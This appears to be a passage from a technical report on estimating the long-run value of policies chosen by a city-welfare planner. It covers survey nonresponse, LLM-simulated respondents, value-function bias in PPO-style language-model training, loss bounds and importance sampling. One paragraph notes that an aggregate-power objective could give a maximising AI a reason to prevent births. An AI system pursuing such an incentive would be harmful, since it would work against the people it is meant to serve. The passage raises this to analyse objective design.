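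Reweighting can fix this if the planner knows who is ill and the ill people who answer resemble those who don't. Without such assumptions, the 48% who didn't answer could have any utility from 0 to 1, so the true average could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.87. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require at least 98% of the panel to answer.

Infants, people with advanced dementia and animals cannot report their utility, so someone else has to estimate it. An error in the estimation method affects all of them in the same direction, so it doesn't average out. If they make up 10% of the population and the method overstates their utility by 0.1, the population average is overstated by 0.01, which uses up the whole tolerance.

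Leaving out future residents is a larger problem, because nearly all of today's residents will be dead within a century and about 37% of the total weight lies beyond that. Berdoz and Wattenhofer avoid the problem by assuming a fixed society whose members never change their preferences. A real planner would need a model of what future people will be like, and errors in that model can significantly distort the total. For example, overstating average utility by 0.05 from year 50 onwards adds 3 points.

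Sometimes the policy determines who will exist. Suppose a housing policy leaves the current million residents at a utility of 0.7 and leads to 500,000 more people with a utility of 0.5. Average utility falls from 0.7 to about 0.63, while the yearly total rises from 700,000 to 950,000. A panel of today's residents would show no change. The planner therefore has to draw its panel from the people in each simulated future and also record the size of that population.

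The headcount matters especially for Heitzig and Potham's objective. They require that adding an all-powerful person leaves aggregate power unchanged. Any other newcomer adds a positive term to the sum of disempowerment, however well that person lives. If the sum covers only people who are alive, a system that maximises aggregate power has a reason to prevent births. Using the panel's average instead of the sum would change this incentive. For example, if everyone has two options and a newcomer has four, the sum of disempowerment rises but the average falls. In their 2025 paper, they acknowledge that population ethics, and the question of who counts as human, could cause problems in very large settings.

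### Simulated respondents

A language model that imitates survey respondents could answer for people who don't reply or don't exist yet. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of imitation on real people. A language model was given each person's answers to more than 500 questions, and then the person and the model both answered new questions in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation across people between their answers and the model's averaged only 0.20. On an accuracy scale where random answers scored 0.629, models given each person's full set of answers scored 0.748, and models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746.

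The simulated people's average answer differed from the real people's by 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the accuracy of a sample of about 10 humans. If utilities in the city had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the error persisted, the discounted total would be off by about 7 points. Simulating a million residents instead of a few thousand would not reduce this error.

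Averages can also look right while the differences between groups are badly wrong. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four language models with real answers to the US General Social Survey and World Values Survey data from 63 countries. When asked for a probability for each possible answer, most of the models came close to the overall distribution. But the models were no better at predicting an individual's answer than a table of what people with the same demographics usually say, and on the world survey they were much worse. They also stereotyped people, in that political views explain about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. When the task was to find the group with the most extreme attitude, the models picked the wrong group in half of the US cases. Larger models stereotyped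 at least as much as the smallest one.

Other work has found the opposite error. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), a model's claims reflected a single view on half of the questions, whatever the demographics of the simulated person. The size of the error also depends on the type of group. In *SimBench* (2025), simulating a specific group instead of the general population lowered a model's score by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 5.0 for political groups, but only 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for gender. These are probably upper limits, because the benchmark used questions on which groups differ most. A planner that relied on such answers could get the city's average roughly right and still send the clinics to the wrong neighbourhoods.

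Simulated answers are safer as a supplement to real ones than as a replacement. The planner can predict everyone's utility with a model, then use a random panel to measure the average error of the predictions and subtract it. If the panel's own answers are complete and honest, the result is unbiased however poor the model is, and a good model reduces the variance. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.20 with real answers, the reduction is at most 4%. Larger gains are possible on narrower tasks. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports efficiency gains of 25–80% from pooling simulated and real answers in two studies of people's choices.

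People not yet born have given no real answers that could be used to correct the model. The builder could run a partial test by training a model only on old surveys and checking its predictions for people born later. The General Social Survey began in 1972, so such a test could reach about 50 years ahead, but 60% of the city planner's weight falls on years after that.

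## Replacing the distant future with a learned estimate

A planner that stops each rollout after 10 years needs a number for everything that comes afterwards. It can take this number from a *value head*, the output of a neural network trained to predict the value function. If V̂ is the value head's prediction and each rollout lasts H years, the planner estimates a policy's value by averaging

Σ_{t<H} γ^t r(s_t) + γ^H V̂(s_H)

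over many rollouts. After 10 years, about 90% of the total weight still lies ahead, so the value head supplies most of the estimate. If its predictions are 2 points too high, the estimate is about 1.8 points too high.

### Full returns and bootstrapping

The simplest training method is to run the policy from many starting states, record the full discounted return of each rollout, and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and those returns. The mean minimises expected squared error, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach the policy's true value in the simulator. Individual returns can be very noisy, however. If half of all futures from a state are worth 100 and half are worth 0, the true value is 50 and every training target is off by 50.

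*Bootstrapping* replaces most of the rollout with the network's own prediction. The target for a state s is r(s) + γV̂(s′), which requires simulating only one year. Suppose the value head predicts 60 for the present state and 62 for next year's, and this year's welfare is 0.6. The target is 0.6 + 0.99 × 62 = 61.98. The difference between the target and the old prediction, here 1.98, is the temporal-difference error, written δ.

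Bootstrapping is attractive for very long sums because it can use real records. Nobody has a record of a city's welfare over 459 years, so full returns have to come from the simulator, and a value head trained on them inherits the simulator's errors. A bootstrapped target needs only two consecutive years of data, and real records contain many such pairs, although they come from the policies of past governments and need careful reweighting.

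A standard technique called generalised advantage estimation moves between the two methods. It adds up the temporal-difference errors along a rollout, using a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The sum estimates the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than the policy's average choice. Learning algorithms raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage. Adding Â_t to the old prediction V̂(s_t) gives a new training target for the value head. At λ = 0, this target uses only the first error, so it equals the one-year bootstrapped target. At λ = 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel and the target is the full return.

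The table shows how this choice affects the city planner, assuming all its predictions start out too high by the same amount and the network fits its targets exactly.

| λ | Share of the error left after one round of training | Weight of welfare 100 years ahead, relative to its proper weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 83% | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The planner takes 69 rounds to halve the error at λ = 0 and four at λ = 0.95. Higher values of λ remove bias faster, but their targets are noisier.

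### Sources of bias

A network has to give the same prediction for states with identical inputs. Suppose its only input is the city's present average utility. A city with sound water pipes that stays at 0.8 forever has a value of 80. A city at 0.8 whose neglected pipes will fail next year, leaving it at 0.3 forever, has a value of 30.5. If the two are equally common in the training data, the best single prediction is about 55, which is wrong by about 25 for both cities. More rollouts don't reduce this error, so the builder has to add the condition of the pipes to the network's inputs and make sure the network is large enough to use it.

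Bootstrapping also passes errors from one state to another. If the prediction for one state is 5 points too high, the target for a state that always leads to it is 4.95 points too high. New fitting errors then add to these. According to *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012), if each round of approximation adds an error of up to ε, the predicted value of a fixed policy can be wrong by about ε/(1 − γ). For the city planner this is 100 times ε, so a fitting error of 0.01 in every round can produce a total error as large as the tolerance.

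Sometimes the errors grow without limit. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) notes that convergence to the optimal values is no longer guaranteed when a neural network replaces a table. For example, suppose a network with a single weight w predicts w for one state and 2w for the next, and both states are truly worth 0. The bootstrapped target for the first state is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. If the training data contains only the step from the first state to the second, w nearly doubles every round, and a prediction of 1 grows to about 926 after ten rounds.

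Data from the policy's own rollouts would prevent this if the city stayed in the second state after reaching it. Each year there would pull w down slightly, because the target is 1.98w and the prediction is 2w, and hundreds of such years would outweigh the one step that pushes w up. Training on full returns would also prevent it, because the targets would be 0 regardless of w. The danger comes from combining bootstrapping, a network that ties different states' predictions together, and data gathered under another policy.

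The network's initial predictions also matter, because the first bootstrapped targets include them. At λ = 0.95, most of a constant initial error remains after the first round.

Finally, predictions are unreliable for states unlike the training data. If the records cover only cities of up to 1.2 million people and a policy doubles a city's population past that size, training has done little to constrain the prediction. A planner that seeks high predictions will also tend to steer towards states whose values the network overestimates. Predictions can become inaccurate even for familiar states when the planner changes its policy, because the true values change while the predictions stay the same.

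### Evidence from language models

Several of these biases appear in experiments on language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and each new token is an action. The only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the final answer, and there is usually no discounting. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly.

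Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, investigated why the PPO algorithm failed on problems that need long chains of reasoning. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its scores fell. Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse partly to the common practice of starting the value model as a copy of the reward model, which is trained to score only complete answers. The value model gave unfinished answers low scores, and the earliest parts the lowest. Because its predictions rose along each answer, every token appeared to improve the expected score. The earliest tokens received the largest false advantages, which pushed the model towards short answers.

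Their other explanation was reward decay. At λ = 0.95, a final reward has a weight of only 0.95^100, or about 0.006, at a point 100 tokens earlier, so the value model learns almost entirely from its own biased predictions.

To correct both problems, Yuan and colleagues first trained the value model on full returns from a fixed policy. They then used λ = 1 for the value model and a lower λ for the policy. They tested this method, VC-PPO, on a 32-billion-parameter model with problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Under the same limit on answer length, the model's accuracy was 5.6% with plain PPO and 41.9% with VC-PPO.

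It is less clear how much each change contributed. Accuracy was 29.4% without separate values of λ, but Yuan and colleagues report the same accuracy for a run that used λ = 1 for both the value model and the policy. The drop may therefore reflect noisier advantages rather than reward decay. With λ = 1 for the value model, the policy did best at λ = 0.99, so a small bias in the advantages was worth the lower variance.

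Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both corrections and added five other changes, including a λ that rises with the length of the answer. The results on AIME 2024 were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| DAPO, which has no value model | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The full method scored 60 to 61 in three repeated runs, but the size of these gains may depend on the setting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models in *TPPO*. With an 8-billion-parameter model, VAPO averaged 37.6% on seven mathematics tests and PPO averaged 37.5%. VAPO did worse than PPO with a 4-billion-parameter model. Their PPO baseline already trained its value model on full returns, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier gains.

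Wang and colleagues also compared the value model's predictions directly with Monte Carlo estimates. At five points during PPO training, the language model wrote 8 answers to each of 64 problems. They cut every answer at nine places, from 10% to 90% of its length, and had the language model complete it about 128 times from each place. They used the share of correct completions to estimate the true value at that place. They then checked whether the value model correctly predicted if the value rose or fell between neighbouring places.

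The value model did no better than chance, agreeing with the Monte Carlo estimates 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one answer, the false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the value model predicted a rise of about 4 points. Noise in the Monte Carlo estimates does not seem to be the main reason for the low agreement. In a separate test, excluding changes smaller than one standard error raised agreement only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

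This happened even though the value model learned from full returns, so unbiased targets are not enough. Every position in an answer receives the same target, 0 or 1, so the network needs many answers to learn which steps affected the result. This matters for the city planner because next year's city will look much the same whether the money goes to clinics or buses. A value head could predict the general level of welfare well and still rank the two options wrongly.

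Wang and colleagues' own method, TPPO, makes the value model predict how much each token changes the odds of success. It adds these changes on a logarithmic scale and converts the sum into a probability. In a comparison with the same language model and training loss, agreement rose only from 50.7% to 52.7%, but the 8-billion-parameter model trained with TPPO averaged 45.9% on the mathematics tests, compared with 37.5% for PPO.

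Other methods avoid learned values. VinePPO (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2024) estimates the value of an unfinished answer by completing it several times and averaging the rewards. This avoids the value network's bias but requires extra sampling during training. GRPO, the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, doesn't estimate the value of unfinished answers. PPO has to train a policy and a value model together, which takes a lot of computation when the models are large (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, *Reinforced MLLM*, 2025). GRPO instead generates a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the correct ones score about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same score, so GRPO penalizes good steps in failed answers.

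### From finished answers to endless welfare

The mathematics answers can take many steps. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens in training, while the city planner's truncation horizon is 459 years. The main difference is that the answers end and a program can check them, so full returns are easy to collect. Wang and colleagues based their comparison on 5.9 million completed answers. For welfare over centuries, the planner has to accept either simulator errors in full returns or errors copied from the learned estimate in bootstrapped returns.

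Reward decay applies directly here, because at λ = 0.95 the training target gives almost no weight to the years beyond the first century, which hold 37% of the objective's weight. The city is an easier case in one respect, because welfare arrives every year instead of once at the end. TPPO would need a new derivation, since it assumes a single final reward of 0 or 1 and no discounting. The experiments are therefore good reason to look for these biases in a welfare planner, but they do not show how large the biases would be or whether the same corrections would work.

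### How a small error can cause a large loss

The usual way to act on a value head is to choose greedily. Each year, the planner takes the action with the highest sum of immediate welfare and γ times the predicted value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit on the damage from wrong predictions. If every prediction is within ε of the state's value under the best policy, the greedy policy loses at most

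2γε/(1 − γ)

compared with the best policy. For γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.5, the bound allows a loss of 99 points out of 100.

The proof first bounds the loss from a single decision. If the prediction is ε too low for the state after the best action and ε too high for the state after another action, the second action can look just as good even though it is worse by up to 2γε, or 0.99 points. If the same mistake recurs every year, the discounted losses add up to 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99 points.

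A very simple city can reach this limit. Suppose the planner chooses each year between programme A, which gives every resident a utility of 1 for that year, and programme B, which gives 0.01. Neither has any lasting effect, so the city is worth 100 after either one, because the planner could choose A from then on. The value head, however, predicts 99.5 after A and 100.5 after B. The two options then have equal scores:

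A: 1 + 0.99 × 99.5 = 99.505

B: 0.01 + 0.99 × 100.5 = 99.505

If the planner breaks the tie in favour of B every year, the residents' utility stays at 0.01 and the policy is worth 1 instead of 100.

Other errors add to the bound. Singh and Yee show that an error of up to α in each year's welfare adds 2α/(1 − γ), so a panel accurate to within 0.01 can add 2 points. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a term for errors in the simulator. That term is about 20 points if the simulator's yearly probabilities are off by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

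The guarantee is weaker still if the planner repeatedly trains a value head for its current policy and then acts greedily on it. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives a long-run bound of 2γε/(1 − γ)² for this procedure, where ε is the error in predicting the current policy's value. With ε = 0.5 the bound is 9,900 points, which is too large to be informative on a scale of 100. A more careful proof could not improve the general formula. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a chain of states in which unfavourable errors produce the full loss in the limit, and concludes that a better guarantee requires a different algorithm.

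### Looking further ahead

The planner can reduce its dependence on the value head by searching H years ahead before using a prediction. If the simulator and the search are both exact, the prediction errors shrink by γ^H before they affect the decision. For a planner that makes a new plan every year, the bound becomes

2γ^H ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.5, this is 100 × 0.99^H. Guaranteeing a loss below 10 points takes 230 years of lookahead, and a loss below 1 point takes 459. By the same argument, guaranteeing a loss below 1 point without a value head takes 917 years, so even a very accurate value head only halves the required lookahead.

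Exact search that deep is impossible for most models, since even a deterministic city has about 10^110 sequences of actions to compare. A deeper search also relies less on the value head and more on the simulator, which is a problem when the simulator is imperfect. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses this combination of simulator and value head, and argues that looking several steps ahead is more robust to some value errors than choosing greedily one step at a time.

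Replanning less often gives a much better theoretical guarantee. *TD-M(PC)²* has a lookahead bound that divides by 1 − γ^H instead of 1 − γ, which fits a planner that carries out each H-year plan to the end. With an exact simulator and search, 10 years of lookahead then keep the loss below 10 points, because errors in the value head can affect the planner's choice only once a decade instead of every year. With three possible actions each year, a deterministic city has only 59,049 possible action sequences over 10 years. In a city with random events, each plan would have to include a response to every possible event, and the planner could not correct a faulty plan until the decade was over.

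### Why the loss is often smaller

The worst case occurs only if the errors favour the worse action, the true difference between the actions is small enough for the errors to outweigh, and the planner faces the same choice every year without correcting its predictions. If every prediction is 5 points too high, the planner loses nothing, because a constant error does not change the ranking of the actions. With ε = 0.5, an action that is worse by more than 0.99 points can never look best.

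Rawat's example of replacing an engine has two states and a discount factor of 0.9, and the predicted values were wrong by up to 4.0. The bound allowed a loss of 72.1, but the actual loss was 2.3, about 3% of that. Repeated evaluation and improvement found the best policy in two steps. Such a small problem gives little indication of the typical loss in a city, but it shows that the bound can greatly overstate the loss.

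Retraining can also correct mistakes if it uses new data from the states that the policy reaches. In the example of programmes A and B, new rollouts after choosing B would total about 1 under the current policy, far below the predicted 100.5, so the next value head would rank A higher.

### Checking the value head with fresh rollouts

The builder cannot calculate Singh and Yee's ε directly, because that requires the optimal values. Singh and Yee note that the builder can instead bound ε by comparing each prediction with the best one-year target and dividing the largest discrepancy by 1 − γ. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.5 this way would require a discrepancy of at most 0.005 in every state, and nobody can check every state in a city with 10^30 of them.

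A more practical check compares the value head with fresh rollouts, much as Wang and colleagues did:

1. The builder runs the chosen policy in the simulator and saves states from different years. These should include states that the policy reaches often and states with unusually high predictions.
2. From each saved state, the builder runs new rollouts under the same policy. None of them may come from the value head's training data.
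3. The average total from each state, minus the prediction, estimates the value head's error there.
4. The builder repeats the comparison for the states that follow each available action, using the same random events for every action where possible. This tests whether the value head ranks the actions correctly.

If the discounted totals have a standard deviation of 5, then 400 rollouts per state give a standard error of 0.25, small enough to detect most errors of a point or more. Rollouts of 600 years keep the truncation error below 0.25. Checking 100 states takes 24 million simulated years, or less than seven hours of computing at a billionth of a second per resident per year.

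The check measures how well the value head predicts the chosen policy's value, but it doesn't show whether a better policy exists. It can also miss rare states, and the builder has to repeat it whenever the policy changes. If the value head learned from the same simulator that the check uses, its predictions can closely match the simulator's results while both are wrong about the real city.

Observations from the real city can provide only a weak independent test of the value head. If its estimates are 5 points too high in every state, the average yearly temporal-difference error is only −0.05. If the yearly error has a standard deviation of 1, the builder would need about 1,600 years of data to distinguish the bias from chance.

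## Reusing data gathered under a different policy

Using records of real cities would avoid the simulator's errors, but those records come from past governments whose policies differed from the one the planner is evaluating. Old rollouts have the same problem whenever the planner changes its policy. The standard way to reuse such data is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to records that are more likely under the new policy than under the old one.

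### Reweighting old records

Suppose past governments spent each year's money on clinics or buses with equal probability, and the new policy chooses clinics 60% of the time. A clinic year then gets an importance weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a bus year gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weight of a record that covers many years is the product of its yearly weights:

w = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / μ(a_t | s_t)

Here μ is the old policy, π is the new one, and a_t is the action in year t. The probabilities of the city's responses are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the planner can calculate the weights without a model of the city.

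To see that the method is unbiased, let f(x) be the discounted welfare in a future x, and let p_μ(x) and p_π(x) be the probabilities of that future under the two policies. The average of the weighted totals over the old data is

E_μ [ w f ] = Σ_x p_μ(x) × (p_π(x)/p_μ(x)) × f(x) = Σ_x p_π(x) f(x) = E_π [ f ]

which is the new policy's value. The first sum covers only futures that can happen under the old policy. The second equality therefore holds if the old policy could have taken every action that the new one takes, in every situation that the new one reaches.

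The planner also has to know the old policy's probabilities, which governments don't publish. If the planner estimated the old chance of clinics at 45% instead of 50%, the weights over 100 years would average about 20 instead of 1. The records must also include whatever influenced the old choices. If governments built clinics when they had private warnings of an epidemic, the years with clinics would look unhealthy, and reweighting would not correct this.

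### How the variance grows with the horizon

With the right probabilities, the yearly weights average 1, but their squares average 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04. If the choices in different years are independent, these averages multiply, so the mean squared weight is about 50 over 100 years and about 66 million over 459. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) takes its name from this exponential growth.

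Suppose the new policy keeps average utility at 0.6, so that every 459-year total is 59.4. Each weighted total then has a standard deviation of about 480,000, and the planner would need more than 900 billion records to bring the standard error down to 0.5. The 18,445 fresh rollouts calculated earlier are enough for any policy in the simulator, so reusing old rollouts over such a horizon would save nothing.

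The variance can overstate the difficulty of the task. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of records needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight under the new policy. For the clinics and buses, the divergence is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.0201 per year. Over 459 years it adds up to 9.24, so the number of records needed is roughly exp(9.24), or about 10,000.

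The two criteria differ because extremely rare futures with enormous weights dominate the mean squared weight. Here, most of the mean squared weight comes from futures in which the government chooses clinics in about 69% of years. A share that high has a probability of only about 1 in 40,000 even under the new policy, so an estimate that misses those futures can still be close to the true value. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that taking the logarithm before averaging reduces the influence of such weights. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) links each criterion to a kind of accuracy. A small mean squared error requires a sample size on the order of the mean squared weight, while the average absolute error can be moderate with far fewer records.

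The planner still needs more than 10,000 records. Half of the new policy's futures have at least 276 clinic years, and the old policy produces such a future only about once in 120,000 records. A sample of 10,000 usually contains none of them, so the estimate typically misses half of the new policy's probability. Even with a million records, it usually misses about a quarter. This shortfall is consistent with Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem, which determines the sample size only up to the typical spread of the log weight. That spread is about 4.3 here, which corresponds to a factor of 70 in the number of records.

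### Smaller weights and the biases they bring

The planner can reduce the variance without adding bias by using *per-step weights*. Welfare in year 10 can't depend on a choice made in year 50, so the planner multiplies each year's welfare only by the weights of earlier choices. In the example with constant utility, this cuts the number of records needed from over 900 billion to about 33 million. Over unlimited time, however, the variance is finite only if the mean squared weight per year is below 1/γ², or about 1.02. With 50/50 data, this means the new policy can choose clinics at most about 57% of the time.

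*Self-normalised weights* divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. If every total is 59.4, the estimate is exactly 59.4, even with one record. However, this method biases the estimate towards the old policy. With one record, the weight cancels out and the estimate is just the total observed under the old policy. More data reduces the bias, but Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the method needs about as many records as weighting without self-normalisation. With too few records, it can give a probability of 1 to an outcome that is rare under the new policy, because the data contain no other outcome.

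*Clipped weights* cap w at a chosen maximum. Suppose a new policy cuts spending on flood defences, and the planner scores a future as −100 if the city has a disastrous flood and 0 otherwise. Such a flood has a probability of 0.01 under the new policy and 0.0001 in the data, so its correct weight is 100. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 100 × 100 = 1. If the planner clips the weight to 10, the estimate of that loss falls to 0.1, which makes the policy look ten times safer than it is.

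Unclipped weights don't help much either if the planner has only 5,000 records. There is a 61% chance that the records contain no disaster, in which case the estimated loss is zero. If they contain exactly one, the estimate is 2. As the number of records grows, the unclipped estimate slowly approaches 1, while the clipped estimate approaches 0.1.

The clipping bias depends on the zero point of the utility scale. If the planner scores the same futures as 0 and 100 instead of −100 and 0, clipping causes no error, because a disaster adds nothing to the total whatever its weight. But if the planner also self-normalises, the estimate is 99.9 instead of the correct 99, so the loss again appears to be 0.1.

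*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a survey, describes a more refined method that stabilises the weights by fitting a distribution to them. This makes better use of the large weights in the data, but it can't account for a disaster that never appears there.

### Adding a value estimate

A *doubly robust estimator* combines the weights with a learned prediction. For a single decision, *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula

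V̂(s) + w × [ r − R̂(s, a) ]

where R̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for an action and V̂(s) is the average prediction under the new policy. The second term uses the records to correct the prediction's error. Jiang and Li extended the idea to sequences of decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are right. If every prediction is 5 points too high, the correction averages −5 and removes the error, as long as the weights average 1. If the predictions are right, the difference in brackets averages zero, so wrong weights add no bias. If both are wrong, part of the error remains. For example, predictions 5 points too high and clipped weights averaging 0.9 leave an error of 0.5. In the flood example, a value head that never predicts a disaster leaves the estimated loss at 0.1.

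Good predictions also reduce the variance, because the weights then multiply only the prediction errors. If the value head is accurate and its yearly temporal-difference errors have a standard deviation of 1, the planner needs about 1.4 million records, each covering 459 years, compared with 33 million for per-step weights in the earlier example. The number of records needed still grows exponentially with the horizon.

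### Weighting states instead of whole futures

Liu and colleagues compare how often the two policies visit each state, which avoids multiplying weights over time. Let d_π(s) be the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state s, and d_μ(s) the same share for the old policy. The planner weights each year's welfare by d_π(s)/d_μ(s). If welfare also depended on that year's action, the planner would multiply this ratio by the single-year weight for the action.

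Liu and colleagues illustrate the gain with states arranged in a circle. If the old policy moves clockwise 60% of the time and the new one moves anticlockwise 60% of the time, the mean squared weight of a whole path is about 5 million after 100 steps. But each policy spends equal time in every state, so the state ratio is always 1. Only the single-step weight remains, and its mean square is about 1.17 however long the path is.

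The planner has to learn the state ratios from data. It can use the fact that the new policy's visits must balance:

d_π(s′) = (1 − γ) d_0(s′) + γ Σ_s P_π(s′ | s) d_π(s)

Here d_0 is the distribution of starting states and P_π gives the new policy's transition probabilities. The share of time spent in a state equals the part that comes from starting there plus the part from arriving from other states. The planner looks for ratios that make the reweighted old data satisfy this equation. It can hardly check each state separately, because the data rarely show two different routes into the same state. Instead, it uses one function to search for the combination of states with the largest imbalance and another to adjust the ratios to remove it.

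Errors in the state ratios bias the value estimate. Liu and colleagues can bound this error if the set of functions used to detect imbalances includes the policy's true value function, which the planner doesn't know. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the ratios with a learned value function, so the estimate is accurate if either the ratios or the value function is accurate.

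State ratios help most when the city's current state depends only on recent budgets. If clinics and buses wear out after 10 years and nothing else depends on earlier budgets, the mean squared state ratio can't exceed 1.04^10, or about 1.5. If they last forever, the state includes the number of clinics ever built. The two policies then lead to increasingly different cities, and the state ratios become as extreme as the weights of whole futures.

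### Importance weights in language-model training

The largest current use of importance weights is in training language models. A model writes a batch of answers, and the training program updates the model several times on that batch. After the first update, the answers come from an older policy than the one being trained. PPO and GRPO, the training algorithms described earlier, therefore weight each token by its new probability divided by its old one, and limit the effect of ratios far from 1.

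Token weights have low variance but are biased, because they correct for the choice of each token but not for the text that led up to it. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) contrasts them with the product of all the token weights in an answer, which is unbiased but has high variance. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new policy, every token weight is 1.01 but their product is about 21,000.

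In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that token weights add noise that builds up over long answers and can make training collapse. They gave each whole answer one weight, the geometric mean of its token weights, which would be 1.01 in the example. GSPO discards answers whose weight is too far from 1. It discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it improved the model more with the same amount of computing. The geometric mean is biased, however, because the unbiased weight is the product of the token weights.

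Some later work defends token weights when the policies are close. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the expected reward for the whole answer. The approximation works if the product of the weights is close to 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. For 1,000 tokens with weights of 1.0001, the product is about 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With weights of 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11.

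Importance weights can matter even before the first update. Training systems often use one program to write answers and another to calculate updates, and rounding differences give the same token slightly different probabilities in each. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) described this mismatch in an August post and proposed correcting it with importance weights. The version in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* caps the weights and is known as truncated importance sampling (TIS).

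The mismatch alone can do serious damage. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared standard software with a program that reproduces the training probabilities exactly. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the standard run began to deteriorate after step 280, and its score on validation problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The exact run reached 0.534. In tests on a smaller model, capping token weights and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch nearly matched the exact program's results.

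Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off between bias and variance. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, so a rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. In one trained model, large importance weights raised the bound on an update's squared error to more than 20 times what it was without correction. Importance weights above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the weights' variance.

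The paper's own method, CIS, sets a tighter cap for tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability. With the paper's settings, the cap is about 3.1 for a token with a probability of 10% and about 1.2 for one at 90%. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests over three training runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
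| Exact token weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| TIS, with a fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

Many of the gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, and the best method is the one Yu and colleagues designed. Other results from the same experiments show more clearly how much the form of clipping matters. On the first model, lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 cut accuracy to 8.9%, and adding a lower limit to CIS, which raised the smallest weights, cut it to 6.0%. Both scores are far below the 28.9% the model scored before this training.

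Researchers still disagree about how much the weights contribute to stability. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), capping or discarding large weights sometimes only delayed the collapse. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) finds that in common settings stability comes from limiting how far each update can move the policy, and that training can do without the correction.

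These experiments give the city planner little reassurance. Language-model training collects fresh answers every few updates, so the old and new policies stay close, and the updates only have to improve the model. The planner has to estimate the value of a policy that may differ from the old one for centuries, and a biased weight that keeps training stable can still make that estimate badly wrong.

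### Checking the weights and the data

A common check is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 10,000 records of 100 years each, the clinic and bus weights give an effective sample size of about 200. *Training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for the training library swift, expresses this measure as a share of the sample and also recommends watching the average weight, which should be close to 1.

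*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives theoretical support for using the effective sample size. If totals are bounded, importance sampling is accurate when the number of records is much larger than the true mean squared weight. But the planner usually estimates that mean from the same records, which may not contain the largest weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis demonstrate the problem with 100 choices, each made with 50/50 odds in the data and 70/30 odds under the new policy. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for every sample size up to a million, even where the actual error was large.

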